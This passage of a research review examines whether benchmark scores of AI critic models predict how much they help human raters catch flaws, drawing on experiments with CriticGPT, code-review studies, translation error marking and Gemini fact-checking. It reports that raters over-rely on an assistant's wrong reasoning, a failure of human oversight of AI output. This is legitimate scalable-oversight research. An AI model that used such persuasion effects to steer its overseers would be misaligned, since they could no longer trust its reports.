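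A critic's comments can save less time when they point out flaws the rater would have found anyway. If that is true of four of the eight flaws the talkative critic found, and the comments on those four save no time, its twenty comments take 100 minutes more than they save.

Trębacz and colleagues gave up some recall for precision, because they expect developers to stop using a reviewer that raises many false alarms. They favored recall over precision for the automatic checks that grade code during training, where nobody has to read the false alarms. A critic that suits one job may therefore be a poor choice for the other, so a single ranking of critics can't work for both.

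False alarms waste less of a rater's time when a critic puts its best comments first. In Yang and colleagues' tests, 89% of the bugs the agents found appeared in the first three comments. A rater who stopped there would miss few of those bugs and would skip much of the noise from a critic that makes many comments.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, reach a similar conclusion from a different model. In their model, a person either accepts an AI's recommendation or solves the task alone, which takes effort. A rational person accepts only when the AI is confident enough, so extra accuracy on low-confidence cases doesn't help, and a less accurate AI can be the better partner. Similarly, a critic's comment doesn't help a rater who can settle it only by redoing the whole analysis.

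The researchers' own tests give this argument mixed support. They trained classifiers to maximise the pair's expected payoff instead of accuracy. On hospital data used to predict patient deaths, the new linear classifier was 0.4 points less accurate but raised the expected payoff from 0.694 to 0.760. However, the payoff from actual outcomes fell from 0.800 to 0.765, and it also fell on the other three real datasets. The argument is sound in principle, but these results don't show that the most accurate AI is often the wrong choice.

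### When the benchmark's order holds

A ranking by recall is also a ranking by uplift under four conditions.

1. Raters treat the critics alike, so a and k are the same for each.
2. A critic with more true flags doesn't owe its lead to duplicates. For critics A and B, a × (A's extra flags) must exceed k × (A's extra duplicates). If every critic has the same overlap λ, this reduces to a > k × λ.
3. The critics waste about the same amount of the rater's time, or the score includes a penalty for false alarms that matches what they cost the rater.
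4. The flaws in the benchmark are like the ones that raters face.

The condition on k is the easiest to break, because a rater may search less when the critic is better. Suppose a rater working alone would find 50 flaws, and a critic flags 50, including 30 of the same ones. If the rater still finds 80% of the 20 that the critic missed, the total is 66. An improved critic flags 60, including 36 of the rater's 50, but the rater now trusts it more and finds only 30% of the other 14. The total falls to 64.2, even though the new critic is better on everything a benchmark would measure.

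There is still a good case for trusting the order of the scores, and it gets stronger as critics improve. Suppose the top-scoring critic flags 95 of the 100 flaws and raters accept every true flag. The raters end up with between 95 and 100 flaws, whatever they find on their own, so a buyer who picks that critic misses at most five flaws that another critic would have helped raters catch. With critic A, which flags 70, the buyer could miss as many as 30, and missed 15 in the example.

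Raters who find few flaws alone have a similar effect, because a critic can duplicate few of their finds. If the rater alone finds 10 of the 100 flaws, a lead of more than 10 flags can't reverse as long as k is no larger than a. McAleese and colleagues describe raters of roughly this kind. Their contractors did worse than the critics on planted bugs, spent a median of 50 minutes on a task, and sometimes lacked the domain knowledge it needed. The researchers note that these contractors do not represent the best that people can do. Overlap matters more for expert raters, who find more flaws alone.

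Critics come closer to finding everything on small jobs than on large ones. In Yang and colleagues' tests on single code changes, the first ten comments from Claude Opus 5 covered 86.0% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 68.6% of those they had missed. On whole projects, the best configuration that Paina and colleagues tested found 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers later fixed. When critics miss that many bugs, one with a higher score could still help a rater less, so the argument from near-perfect recall is persuasive for short, self-contained work and weak for large audits.

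Even when scores are near the maximum, a critic with a higher score can help raters less if they accept fewer of its comments. Suppose there are 100 flaws to find. One critic flags 95, and raters accept 70% of its flags, perhaps because its explanations are hard to follow. Another flags 85, and raters accept 90%. Raters get 66.5 flaws from the first critic and 76.5 from the second. Even if they find all five flaws that the first critic missed, their total with that critic is only 71.5.

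## Experiments in which critics assisted raters

Measuring *a* and *k* requires giving critiques to raters, which few researchers have done. Saunders and colleagues tested a critic of summaries in 2022, and McAleese and colleagues and Tufano and colleagues tested critics of code in 2024. All three teams used models that are now several generations old, and today's critics find many more flaws, so the measured effect sizes are out of date. The findings about how raters behave are probably less out of date, since people still have to read a comment and decide whether to believe it and how much further to look.

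### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues worked with short summaries that each cover one aspect of a longer text. In one example, a story describes a quiet king who does every job himself, and its last words reveal that he is Steve, a character in the video game Minecraft. The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the summary should mention the video game.

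Raters received a summary and a passage of very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, and listed as many flaws in the summary as they could find. They had no time limit, and the instructions told them to read only as much of the passage as they needed. Each question had three summaries, one written by the team's best model, one written by a person in good faith, and one written by the same person with a deliberately hidden flaw. Six raters worked on each question, so one rater judged each summary with the critic's help and another judged it without.

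Assisted raters saw up to eight critiques of the summary. These were sorted by the critic's estimates of how helpful each one was, which raters could also see. Raters could click to copy a critique into their own list and edit it, though they edited only 15.3% of the ones they copied.

Assisted raters listed about 50% more flaws than unassisted raters, with increases for all three kinds of summary. They found something to criticise in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for unassisted raters. They also rated the model's summaries lower, at an average of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. They took slightly longer, mostly because they had more to write down.

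The assisted raters' longer lists might have included false alarms copied from the critic, which had to write critiques even for a perfect summary. To check, the researchers asked the people who had hidden the flaws to judge the raters' lists. They considered 71% of the assisted raters' critiques valid, slightly below the 73% for unassisted raters. With assistance, valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary. These figures imply that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

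In the cleanest test, raters found 45% of hidden flaws with the critic's help, up from 27% without it. The paper describes this as finding them 50% more often, but 45 is two-thirds more than 27. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the difference is around two and a half times its own standard error. That is decent evidence that this critic helped, but how much it helped is uncertain.

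Assisted raters listed 1.5 times as many critiques as unassisted raters. They copied about as many from the critic as unassisted raters wrote, so they must have written only about half as many of their own. This drop doesn't prove that they searched less, because the critic had probably already mentioned some of the flaws they would otherwise have reported.

Because only the best model assisted raters, the evidence favouring larger models comes from separate helpfulness ratings, for which each model criticised its own summaries. The larger models did better even though their summaries were harder to criticise. (Raters found nothing wrong with over 30% of the best models' summaries and under 15% of the worst model's.) But these ratings don't measure uplift, because raters only had to decide whether a critique made a fair point, and nobody asked whether they would have noticed the flaw without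 it.

The rating can also understate how much a critic helps. People judged the best model's critiques substantially less helpful than human-written ones, yet the model's critiques still helped raters find flaws.

Another test by Saunders and colleagues came closer to measuring the value of critiques at several model sizes. A model wrote two answers to the same question and critiqued both, and a person marked how severe the valid criticisms were. The researchers then picked the answer with the less severe criticism and compared it with the model's typical answer. The chosen answers were better, and the advantage may have grown slightly with model size. This mildly supports the idea that stronger critics help people more. However, the same model wrote the answers and the critiques, so both changed with size, and the test did not include a person judging the answers without critiques for comparison.

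In the same test, choosing answers by the model's verdicts worked better than choosing by its critiques, and on summaries the gap stayed about the same at every model size. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a shorter account of the work, interprets this to mean that models can detect some flaws that they can't or don't describe. A benchmark that scores verdicts would give a critic credit for detecting those flaws, even though this wouldn't help a rater.

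The task was also easy. People needed only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary, which left little room for a critic to help, and Saunders and colleagues warn that the result might not carry over to harder tasks. They also trained the critic to imitate critiques by the same pool of raters it later assisted, so it was unlikely to raise a point that none of them would have thought of. That probably made its comments easy to accept, but it would also have made them overlap more with what raters find alone.

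### CriticGPT and its contractors

McAleese and colleagues had contractors review Python code that ChatGPT had written. Some contractors started with an empty form, and others with a form containing CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. The second group often deleted comments and less often added their own. Other contractors then compared the critiques four at a time without knowing who or what had written them. They scored each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it missed any clear and severe problem (the researchers call this comprehensiveness) and whether it contained a nitpick or a made-up bug.

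The experiment measured the quality of the critiques that people wrote with a critic's help. It did not measure whether they then rated the code more accurately.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, but only about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own. They contributed mainly by removing some of its false alarms, so their critiques contained fewer nitpicks and made-up bugs than CriticGPT's, though still more than those of unassisted contractors. Judges preferred the assisted contractors' critiques to the unassisted contractors' in 60.4% of comparisons, and preferred CriticGPT's to the unassisted contractors' in 62.8%, a difference too small to separate the two.

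The team results come from code in which an earlier rater had already noticed a clear problem. These bugs occurred naturally, which is an advantage over planted ones, but they are all bugs that a person can catch. A critic helps most with bugs that people miss, so this test may understate how much CriticGPT could help.

CriticGPT's lead over contractors on planted bugs and the 63% preference for its critiques are both static measures. McAleese and colleagues scored a range of critics on these measures, including prompted ChatGPT and several versions of CriticGPT, but their written results and table of preference rates cover only one kind of team, contractors with CriticGPT. They therefore have a ranking of critics but only one uplift to compare it with.

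Which critic ranked higher depended on whether the bugs were planted or naturally occurring. A version of CriticGPT trained with reinforcement learning and run without search caught more planted bugs than ChatGPT, but could be less comprehensive on naturally occurring bugs. The researchers think one reason is that this version is more cautious, so it makes fewer false claims but also misses more. They also found that it had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. If contractors had worked with both critics on the same code, at most one of these rankings could have matched the order of how much the critics helped them.

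The search step gave the researchers an easy way to make more critics. The program forces the model to begin a quotation from the answer, so that it has to comment on something, and samples four continuations. A reward model, trained to predict how people grade critiques, scores the continuations, and the best two go on to the next round. After four rounds there are 28 candidate critiques, and the program chooses the one with the highest value of

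reward score + length bonus × number of quoted passages.

A larger bonus gives a longer critique, which catches more bugs but also raises more false alarms. The researchers tried four bonus sizes, which gave critiques averaging two, three, four or five quoted passages. The same model could therefore be used as four critics, each with a different balance of recall and precision.

McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance most improves the work of human annotators, because collecting separate RLHF ratings at each setting would have cost too much. Their main results use the setting that produced about four quoted passages. Nobody had shown that raters do better with four comments than with two, though four may be a sensible default.

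The paper's appendix contains a less favourable result. McAleese and colleagues collected pairs of solutions to hard programming problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had twenty minutes to pick the correct solution. They could read a critique of each solution but could not run the code. Critiques from an early, GPT-4-sized critic raised their accuracy slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the researchers call the results "broadly negative".

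They suspect that the comparison was lopsided, because ChatGPT needed many attempts to produce a passing solution to such hard problems, whereas the critic had one attempt at finding the bug in the failing one. A later critic with the search step might have done better. Still, this is the only experiment in the paper that checks raters' final judgments against known correct answers, and the critic improved those judgments little or not at all. A critic's good score on bugs in everyday code is therefore weak evidence of how much it will help raters on problems that are hard for the critic too.

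### A real review and a perfect one

Tufano and colleagues came closer to comparing two critics. They had 29 developers, 28 of them working professionals, review small Java or Python programs, such as a maze generator, a stopwatch and a to-do list. The developers had an average of 11.4 years of programming experience, and the programs were between 75 and 528 lines long. The researchers had planted 48 issues across twelve programs. Some were bugs, such as a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of 16, but most were maintenance problems, such as duplicated code or comments that no longer matched the code.

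The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. Developers reviewed the code with no help, started from a review by ChatGPT Plus (running GPT-4), or started from a review that covered every planted issue and nothing else. The researchers wrote that last review themselves, had ChatGPT reword it, and told developers it was generated automatically.

| | No review provided | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
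|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in the provided review, average | – | 42% | 100% |
| Issues of any kind in the provided review, average | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Planted issues in the final review, median | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Issues of any kind in the final review, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that developers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review, average | 42 | 56 | 57 |

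Developers with ChatGPT's review reported 53% more issues than developers without one, almost the same increase as in the summary experiment. Unlike the assisted raters in that experiment, however, they did not find more of the planted flaws. Two other developers graded the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the extra issues that unassisted developers found averaged 1.8, and the extra issues from ChatGPT averaged 1.6. The two graders agreed only modestly, but the pattern suggests that ChatGPT mostly added minor points, so measuring uplift by counting issues would have made this critic look effective.

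### Why ChatGPT's review didn't help

Developers kept an average of 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised. The average counts, 7.1 kept out of 8.8 raised, give 81% instead, presumably because the 89% is an average of the percentages for each review.

Developers with ChatGPT's review reported more issues than unassisted developers but commented on fewer different lines, 371 compared with 484. On the Java program that converts numbers, three unassisted developers raised eight issues in places where neither of the others had commented. With ChatGPT's review, two developers raised only three such issues. Tufano and colleagues conclude that a ready-made review draws reviewers towards the places it mentions, and that developers found hardly any planted issues beyond those ChatGPT had reported.

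The model from the previous section gives a rough estimate of this effect. If ChatGPT and the developers had found issues independently, and developers had accepted every true comment and kept searching as before, they would have ended with 71%. They ended with about 50%. If the finds were independent, this implies a *k* of 0.28, meaning that developers missed almost three-quarters of the issues they would otherwise have found outside ChatGPT's review. But if ChatGPT had reported only issues that developers would have found anyway, the same 50% would fit a *k* of 1. The overlap was probably between these two cases, so the shrinking number of lines is better evidence that attention narrowed.

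The study is also too small to rule out a useful effect. Tufano and colleagues' regression estimates that ChatGPT's review had almost exactly zero effect on the odds of finding a planted issue. But for a developer who finds half the issues alone, the 95% interval for the share found with the review runs from about 33% to about 66%. A gain of 16 points or a similar loss would fit the data. The researchers warn that the experiment may lack statistical power.

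Developers given either review took longer on average than those without one, though the differences were not statistically significant. Even with the complete review, in which every comment was correct, developers spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for those who wrote from scratch. Tufano and colleagues attribute this to developers still having to understand each comment and check it against the code. They recommend using an automated review as a further check after the person has finished.

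### Two critics, one of them artificial

Of the three experiments, this one comes closest to the comparison that the question requires. Developers from the same pool reviewed the same programs with help from two sources, both apparently automatic. The source with higher recall also gave more uplift, about 50 points at 100% recall compared with none at 42%.

That agreement is weak evidence, partly because two critics would fall in the same order half the time by chance. Also, a review that lists every planted issue leaves developers nothing to find, so accepting its comments is enough to score close to 100%. The condition did show that developers accept nearly all short, correct comments, which is useful to know because they could have distrusted a machine's comments and rejected many of them.

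The complete review was also shorter than ChatGPT's, contained no false alarms, and was written by the people who had planted the issues. Any of these differences could have made developers more willing to accept it, so the gain may not be due to recall alone.

We also can't infer from the two points what happens between them, where today's critics are. A straight line would predict an uplift of 24 points for a critic with 70% recall. That could be about right if developers accepted every true comment, because they would then find at least 70% of the issues. But if false alarms made them suspicious and they accepted only 70% of the true comments, they would find 49% of the issues through the critic, and any uplift would have to come from their own searching. The study's results are compatible with either outcome.

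### Translation errors, marked by several systems

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have given raters written critiques from two or more models and reported results for each model. The closest work comes from machine translation, where professional raters mark the words that contain an error and label its type and severity. Software can also produce these marks, which work like very short critiques with no explanation.

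Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, gave raters translations in which an automatic system had already marked errors. The time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31, and the quality of the ratings stayed the same. So assistance can save time in this kind of work, perhaps because a rater can check a marked word faster than a comment about a program's logic.

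*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) used two critics. Professional translators revised error marks from GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4, and from a version of AutoMQM that Google fine-tuned from Gemini 1.0 Pro. They worked on news text translated from Chinese to English and from English to German, and didn't know where the marks came from.

Translation errors have no answer key, so the researchers used a standard made of marks that people had made and then revised. Raters who started from automatic marks agreed with that standard more than raters who started without them. On one measure of overlap, where 1 is perfect agreement, the score rose from 0.332 to 0.375 for Chinese to English and from 0.368 to 0.428 for English to German. The gains were smaller against a second version of the standard, and one was zero. Raters who started from automatic marks also took 12% less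 time on Chinese to English and 2% less on English to German.

These raters deleted or changed about half of the automatic marks and kept searching, adding about two new marks for each one they had received. They ended up with roughly as many marks as unassisted raters make, so there was little sign of the narrowing that Tufano and colleagues saw. This might be because the automatic systems marked far fewer errors than people do, or because the raters did this work regularly.

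Some raters were still too trusting. In a separate test, the researchers added invented errors, labeled as severe, to the errors a person had marked. Raters left 13% of the invented errors unchanged in the Chinese-to-English data and 25% in the English-to-German data, and one rater left 79% unchanged. Whether a critic helps or misleads evidently depends partly on the rater.

Riley and colleagues pooled the results for the two systems, so the study does not show which one helped raters more. Different raters revised each system's marks on the same documents, so someone with the data could calculate the uplift for each system separately. Riley and colleagues also caution that marks from a worse system might not have helped at all.

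*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) reported results for several sources of help, but its participants corrected translations rather than rating them. In the main task, 24 professional translators edited machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Some saw plain text, and others saw text with likely errors highlighted. Each set of highlights came from one of three sources: a detector trained on human error marks, the translation model's own uncertainty, or the places that at least two of three earlier human editors had changed.

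The researchers scored the highlights on a form of recall, the percentage of the text changed by unassisted translators that was highlighted. The human highlights covered 55% of the changed text in Italian and 40% in Dutch. The uncertainty-based highlights covered 37% and 31%, and the trained detector's covered 35% and 24%.

The translators' results only weakly matched that ranking. No kind of highlight made them consistently faster. In Italian, translations edited with the human highlights contained the fewest errors, but the differences were smaller in Dutch, and overall quality scores barely differed between conditions. Translators found the highlights, including the human ones, fairly accurate but not very useful. Sarti and colleagues conclude that making highlights more accurate may not be enough to make them more useful.

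Translators working into Italian changed more than twice as much text with highlights as without them, while those working into Dutch changed a third less. Both groups used the same interface and the translations were similar in quality, so the difference probably came from the translators and their habits.

Highlights did help with thirteen serious errors that the researchers had planted, such as a deleted "no" in a medical result. Translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of these errors than translators without them, though most said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would have missed. But there were only three translators per condition in each language, and one planted error is almost 8% of the set, so the experiment can't establish which kind of highlight helped most.

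## Experiments that changed only what raters were shown

In Sarti and colleagues' experiment, more accurate highlights did little to help translators, so a critic's usefulness probably depends partly on how its output is presented. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by showing different raters different parts of the output of a fact-checking assistant, in effect a critic of single sentences. The assistant's accuracy was the same throughout, so differences in how much it helped had to come from the display or the raters.

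### One assistant, nine displays

The sentences came from replies that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical one, from an answer about why some lakes are green, says that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each of the 1,918 sentences as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

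The assistant is a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers trained on human fact-checkers' demonstrations. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains what they imply for each claim, and judges whether the sentence is accurate. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common judgment, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the assistant's confidence.

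The assistant rated 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters recruited online. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time. Jain and colleagues wanted people to rate these sentences and the assistant to handle the rest, so they measured uplift on them.

The experiment used ten separate groups of about 72 raters each. One group worked without the assistant. Eight saw some combination of its search results, selected evidence (quotations with links), reasoning, judgments and confidence. The last saw two full reports side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. All ten groups could search the web themselves.

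The table shows how often raters were right under five of the ten conditions. The last two columns split the 280 sentences by whether the assistant's own judgment was right, including for conditions where raters never saw that judgment.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
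| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same plus reasoning and judgments | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposing reports | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. (One chart caption gives the unassisted accuracy as 69.3%, but the statistical results use 67.3%, which also fits the split.)

The only display that gave a statistically significant gain showed raters the search results and evidence without the assistant's conclusions. Their accuracy was 6 points higher than that of raters without the assistant.

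Splitting the results by whether the assistant was right explains why the fuller display helped less. Showing reasoning and judgments together raised accuracy by about 15 points where the assistant was right, the most of any display, but lowered it by about 16 where the assistant was wrong. The assistant was right on only three sentences in five, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Adding the confidence score made little difference. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given before the team had results to share, Bridgers (2024) warned that an assistant can help on average and still make raters worse on the items it gets wrong.

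Evidence may be safer because raters have to draw their own conclusion from it. The evidence can also be sound when the assistant's conclusion is wrong. Jain and colleagues concede that they split the items only by the final judgment, so some of those they count as "wrong" may have included good quotations. The two opposing reports caused no detectable over-reliance, but they didn't help either. Raters may have ignored them, since together they were twice as long as the next longest display.

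The harm is better established than the benefit. The evidence-only gain had a p-value of 0.023. If nine useless displays were tested independently, there would be about a one in five chance of at least one showing a significant gain by luck. The loss from reasoning and judgments had a p-value below 0.001, and it recurred when the researchers repeated that condition with bonus pay for accurate raters.

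### How to tell over-reliance from ordinary error

The share of wrong advice that people follow overstates over-reliance, because people would have made some of the same mistakes without the advice. Raters who saw nothing from the assistant were wrong on 38.5% of the sentences it got wrong, since some sentences mislead both people and models.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measure whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Ten used something close to the simple count. Another ten asked people for an answer before showing the advice and looked at what changed. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the two measures that this makes possible, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023:

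relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the person corrects after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers that the person keeps after wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

If a rater first gets 20 items wrong on which the advice is right, and then corrects 12 of them, relative AI reliance is 60%. If the rater also starts with 10 right answers on which the advice is wrong, and keeps 7, relative self-reliance is 70%. A perfect rater would score 100% on both. A rater who always follows the advice scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and a rater who never follows it scores the reverse.

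Jain and colleagues' raters saw the assistant's output from the start, so they gave no answers before seeing it. The researchers instead measured over-reliance by comparing assisted and unassisted raters on the sentences that the assistant got wrong. That comparison still gives limits on the two measures if we assume that the assisted raters would have done as well alone as the unassisted raters did.

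When raters saw the assistant's reasoning and judgments, their accuracy on the sentences it got right rose from 71.3% to 86%. They therefore accepted at least 51% of the corrections they needed (14.7 of 28.7 points of error). On the sentences the assistant got wrong, their accuracy fell from 61.5% to about 45%, so they kept at most 73% of the answers they would have got right alone. When raters saw only the evidence, they accepted at least 28% of the corrections they needed, and there is no sign that they gave up right answers on balance.

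Asking raters for a first answer before showing them the critique gives cleaner numbers, but it can also change the behaviour being measured. Raees and Papangelis list only a few techniques that improved reliance, and these include ones that force people to think before they see the advice. The mammogram readers also did better when they searched before seeing the software's marks. A study that asks for a first answer may therefore understate over-reliance in a job where the critic's comments are on screen from the start.

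### How much the assistant's accuracy matters under each display

The split also allows a rough estimate of what a better assistant would have added. If p is the share of items on which the assistant is right, then

uplift = p × (change when it is right) + (1 − p) × (change when it is wrong).

The changes are +8.0 and +2.5 points when raters see only evidence, and +14.7 and −16.5 points when they also see reasoning and judgments. Suppose raters would respond the same way to assistants of different accuracy.

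| Assistant right on | Uplift, evidence only | Uplift, evidence with reasoning and judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 60.5% of items (as in the experiment) | +5.8 points | +2.4 points |
| 74% | +6.6 | +6.6 |
| 87.7% | +7.3 | +10.9 |

Raters are better off without the assistant's conclusions below about 74% and with them above it. The figures in the last row are probably too high, since raters do better alone on easier sentences and have less to gain. But Jain and colleagues found that some other displays beat the evidence-only display on sentences where the assistant was more confident.

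Accuracy also matters far more when raters see the assistant's reasoning and judgments. Ten more points of accuracy would then add about 3 points of uplift, compared with about half a point when raters see only evidence. A benchmark that scores verdicts could therefore be a decent guide to uplift for a team that shows raters the verdicts, but close to useless for a team that shows only evidence, which would need to know how good the assistant's quotations are.

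*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) provides a partial check on the estimate. In the study, 80 online workers judged whether claims written to fool people were true. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, was right on 78% of the claims. At that accuracy, the formula predicts that workers would do about equally well with ChatGPT's explanations and with passages from Wikipedia. Workers were 74% accurate with the explanations and 73% accurate with the passages, compared with 59% with neither.

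Explanations and passages again failed in different ways. When the explanation was wrong, workers who read it were right 35% of the time, compared with 49% for workers with no help and 54% for those who read the passages. Workers with explanations were faster, though, taking about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. Each condition had 16 people, so the match with the formula may be partly luck, but the asymmetry is large in both studies.

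### What persuades raters

Shah and colleagues worry that raters shown an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which would defeat the purpose of human review. Other experiments that kept the AI the same suggest that deference depends on display details that have little to do with whether the advice is right.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with help from an AI that combined two assessments, one based on photos and one on the car's specifications. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two agreed, so agreement did not make its advice more likely to be right. Participants who could see that the assessments agreed still followed the advice more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Seeing them disagree had no effect. Raters who are shown that three critics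 flagged the same line could similarly follow the critics more often whether or not they are right, especially as critics tend to make the same errors.

Explanations did no significant harm in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), which gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on factual claims and two source documents they could open in the same window. Participants accepted the AI's wrong verdicts 35.5% of the time with no explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. The differences were not significant. About two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, far more than usually click on links to outside sources.

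Every participant in Warren and colleagues' experiment saw the AI's verdict and its certainty, including those who got no explanation. The experiment therefore shows that adding an explanation to a verdict need not make things worse when the sources are close at hand, but it can't show whether people would have done better without the verdict. For that reason it isn't a clear counterexample to Jain and colleagues' result, even though their raters also had evidence in view when the reasoning misled them. Warren and colleagues' participants were also choosing between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, which may have made them more suspicious of the prediction than a true-or-false question would.

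The form of help can matter more than any of these cues. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to a question, and tended to fix on the first and discount the second even when the second was right. In another condition, the model split each question into parts and passed the parts it was unsure of to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not improve it on detecting deception, because the parts covered the topic of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and not whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. These results rest on about fifteen questions per dataset, so the effect sizes are very uncertain.

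### When raters get better

Jain and colleagues later ran a third wave of experiments with raters from the same pool, many of whom had practised on this task or on similar ones for other teams. Unassisted raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, they were right on 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the second wave.

On those 280 sentences, the evidence display, which had helped most before, gave no detectable improvement. The fullest display, with reasoning, judgments and confidence, had shown no clear effect before but now lowered accuracy to 70.0%, a significant loss of about 4 points. The assistant's benchmark score was the same as before.

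Over the whole set of 1,918 sentences, assisted raters were still more accurate than unassisted ones, though less accurate than the assistant alone. In the third wave, practised raters gained nothing on sentences where this critic was weak, but that doesn't show that critics can't help them.

Paying raters for accuracy had an effect similar to practice. In a side experiment, raters were offered a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Without assistance, their accuracy on the sentences that the assistant got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. The advantage of seeing evidence shrank to 3.5 points and was no longer significant. Raters still over-relied on the assistant's reasoning and judgments.

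The change in raters also complicates the paper's main result. When the assistant rated the sentences it was confident about and raters with evidence handled the other 280, the combination was 91.3% accurate. The assistant alone scored 87.7%, and the same arrangement with raters who had no evidence scored 89.3%. But the ratings without evidence came from the first wave, while those with evidence came later, from a pool that included people with practice. In the third wave, where both groups worked in the same period, the combination was 90.5% accurate with evidence and 90.3% without. Dividing the work by confidence clearly improved accuracy, but the extra gain from evidence may have come mostly from practice.

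Amin and colleagues' model may explain why better raters gain less. In the model, people double-count the clues that both they and the AI have. A weak AI therefore makes them less accurate once they already have more than half of its clues, and the harm grows with the overlap. A practised rater who searches the web well will probably find more of the pages that the assistant found, which raises the overlap. Nobody measured the overlap in this experiment, so the explanation is only plausible.

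AI assistance doesn't always help skilled people less. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) summarises studies of customer support, consulting and programming. Less experienced workers gained most in some studies, and experts gained most in others. In a few, AI slowed experts down or lowered the quality of their work. Time may be one reason the results differ, with less skilled workers gaining more under tight limits and experts gaining more with unlimited time.

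It is also uncertain how much individual raters improved in Jain and colleagues' study. The waves drew on a shared pool, and the paper compares the averages of whoever took part in each wave, so some of the change could come from weaker raters dropping out. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study with repeated sessions in which people did better with AI help, but their accuracy before receiving it did not detectably improve. A developer therefore can't count on an assistant to train its raters, or assume that their skill has stayed the same since uplift was last measured.

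### What follows for a ranking of critics

Jain and colleagues' assistant has a single benchmark score, but its measured uplift on the same 280 sentences ranged from a gain of 6 points to a loss of 4, depending on the display and on when the raters did the work. Both factors evidently matter, but the notation U(i), for the uplift of critic i, leaves them out, and a benchmark score doesn't capture either.

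The size of the effect is probably specific to this setting. The researchers chose the 280 sentences because the assistant was unsure of them, and it was less accurate on them than the raters were, so deferring to it tended to make the raters' judgments worse. Deferring would do less damage with a critic that is better than its raters, as CriticGPT was on planted bugs. Current models are also far better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, so an assistant built today would give fewer wrong judgments. Still, teams that let AI settle the easy cases will send their raters the hard ones, like those in this experiment.

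The raters were crowd workers. The researchers had screened them for general competence but not for fact-checking. Experts might spot wrong explanations more often, or benefit less from correct ones. Judging whether one sentence is accurate is also simpler than reviewing a long document, where a critic can mislead raters and also narrow their attention, as ChatGPT's reviews seem to have done with developers.

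The most important limit is that the experiment used only one assistant. A display that lowers every critic's uplift by 4 points leaves their ranking unchanged. The ranking can change only if the display affects critics differently, and an experiment with one model can't detect that. If anything, the estimates above favour the benchmark, because a more accurate assistant gives more uplift under both displays. A team that shows every critic's output in the same way could therefore still use benchmark scores to pick the most helpful critic, as long as its raters don't respond differently to different critics.

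A benchmark's ranking of critics is a less reliable guide to how much they help when each critic comes with its own interface. By the same estimates, an assistant that is right on 68% of items and shows its reasoning and judgments would add 4.7 points. An assistant that is right on 60.5% and shows only evidence would add 5.8 points, although a benchmark that scores verdicts would rank it lower.

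## Experiments that compared stronger and weaker assistants

To test a ranking of critics, researchers need to give raters at least two of them. Tufano and colleagues gave developers two levels of review, but wrote the better one themselves. Other studies varied a different kind of assistant, such as a chatbot that answers questions or a tool that writes code. They measured each assistant alone to get its solo score, then measured people working with it.

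This evidence is indirect. These assistants do part of the task for the person, whereas a critic comments on existing work. Most of the models also date from 2023 and 2024, and today's are far stronger. The relation between how well an assistant scores alone and how well a person and assistant do together may still hold for critics, but it varies a good deal between studies.

### Debaters and their judges

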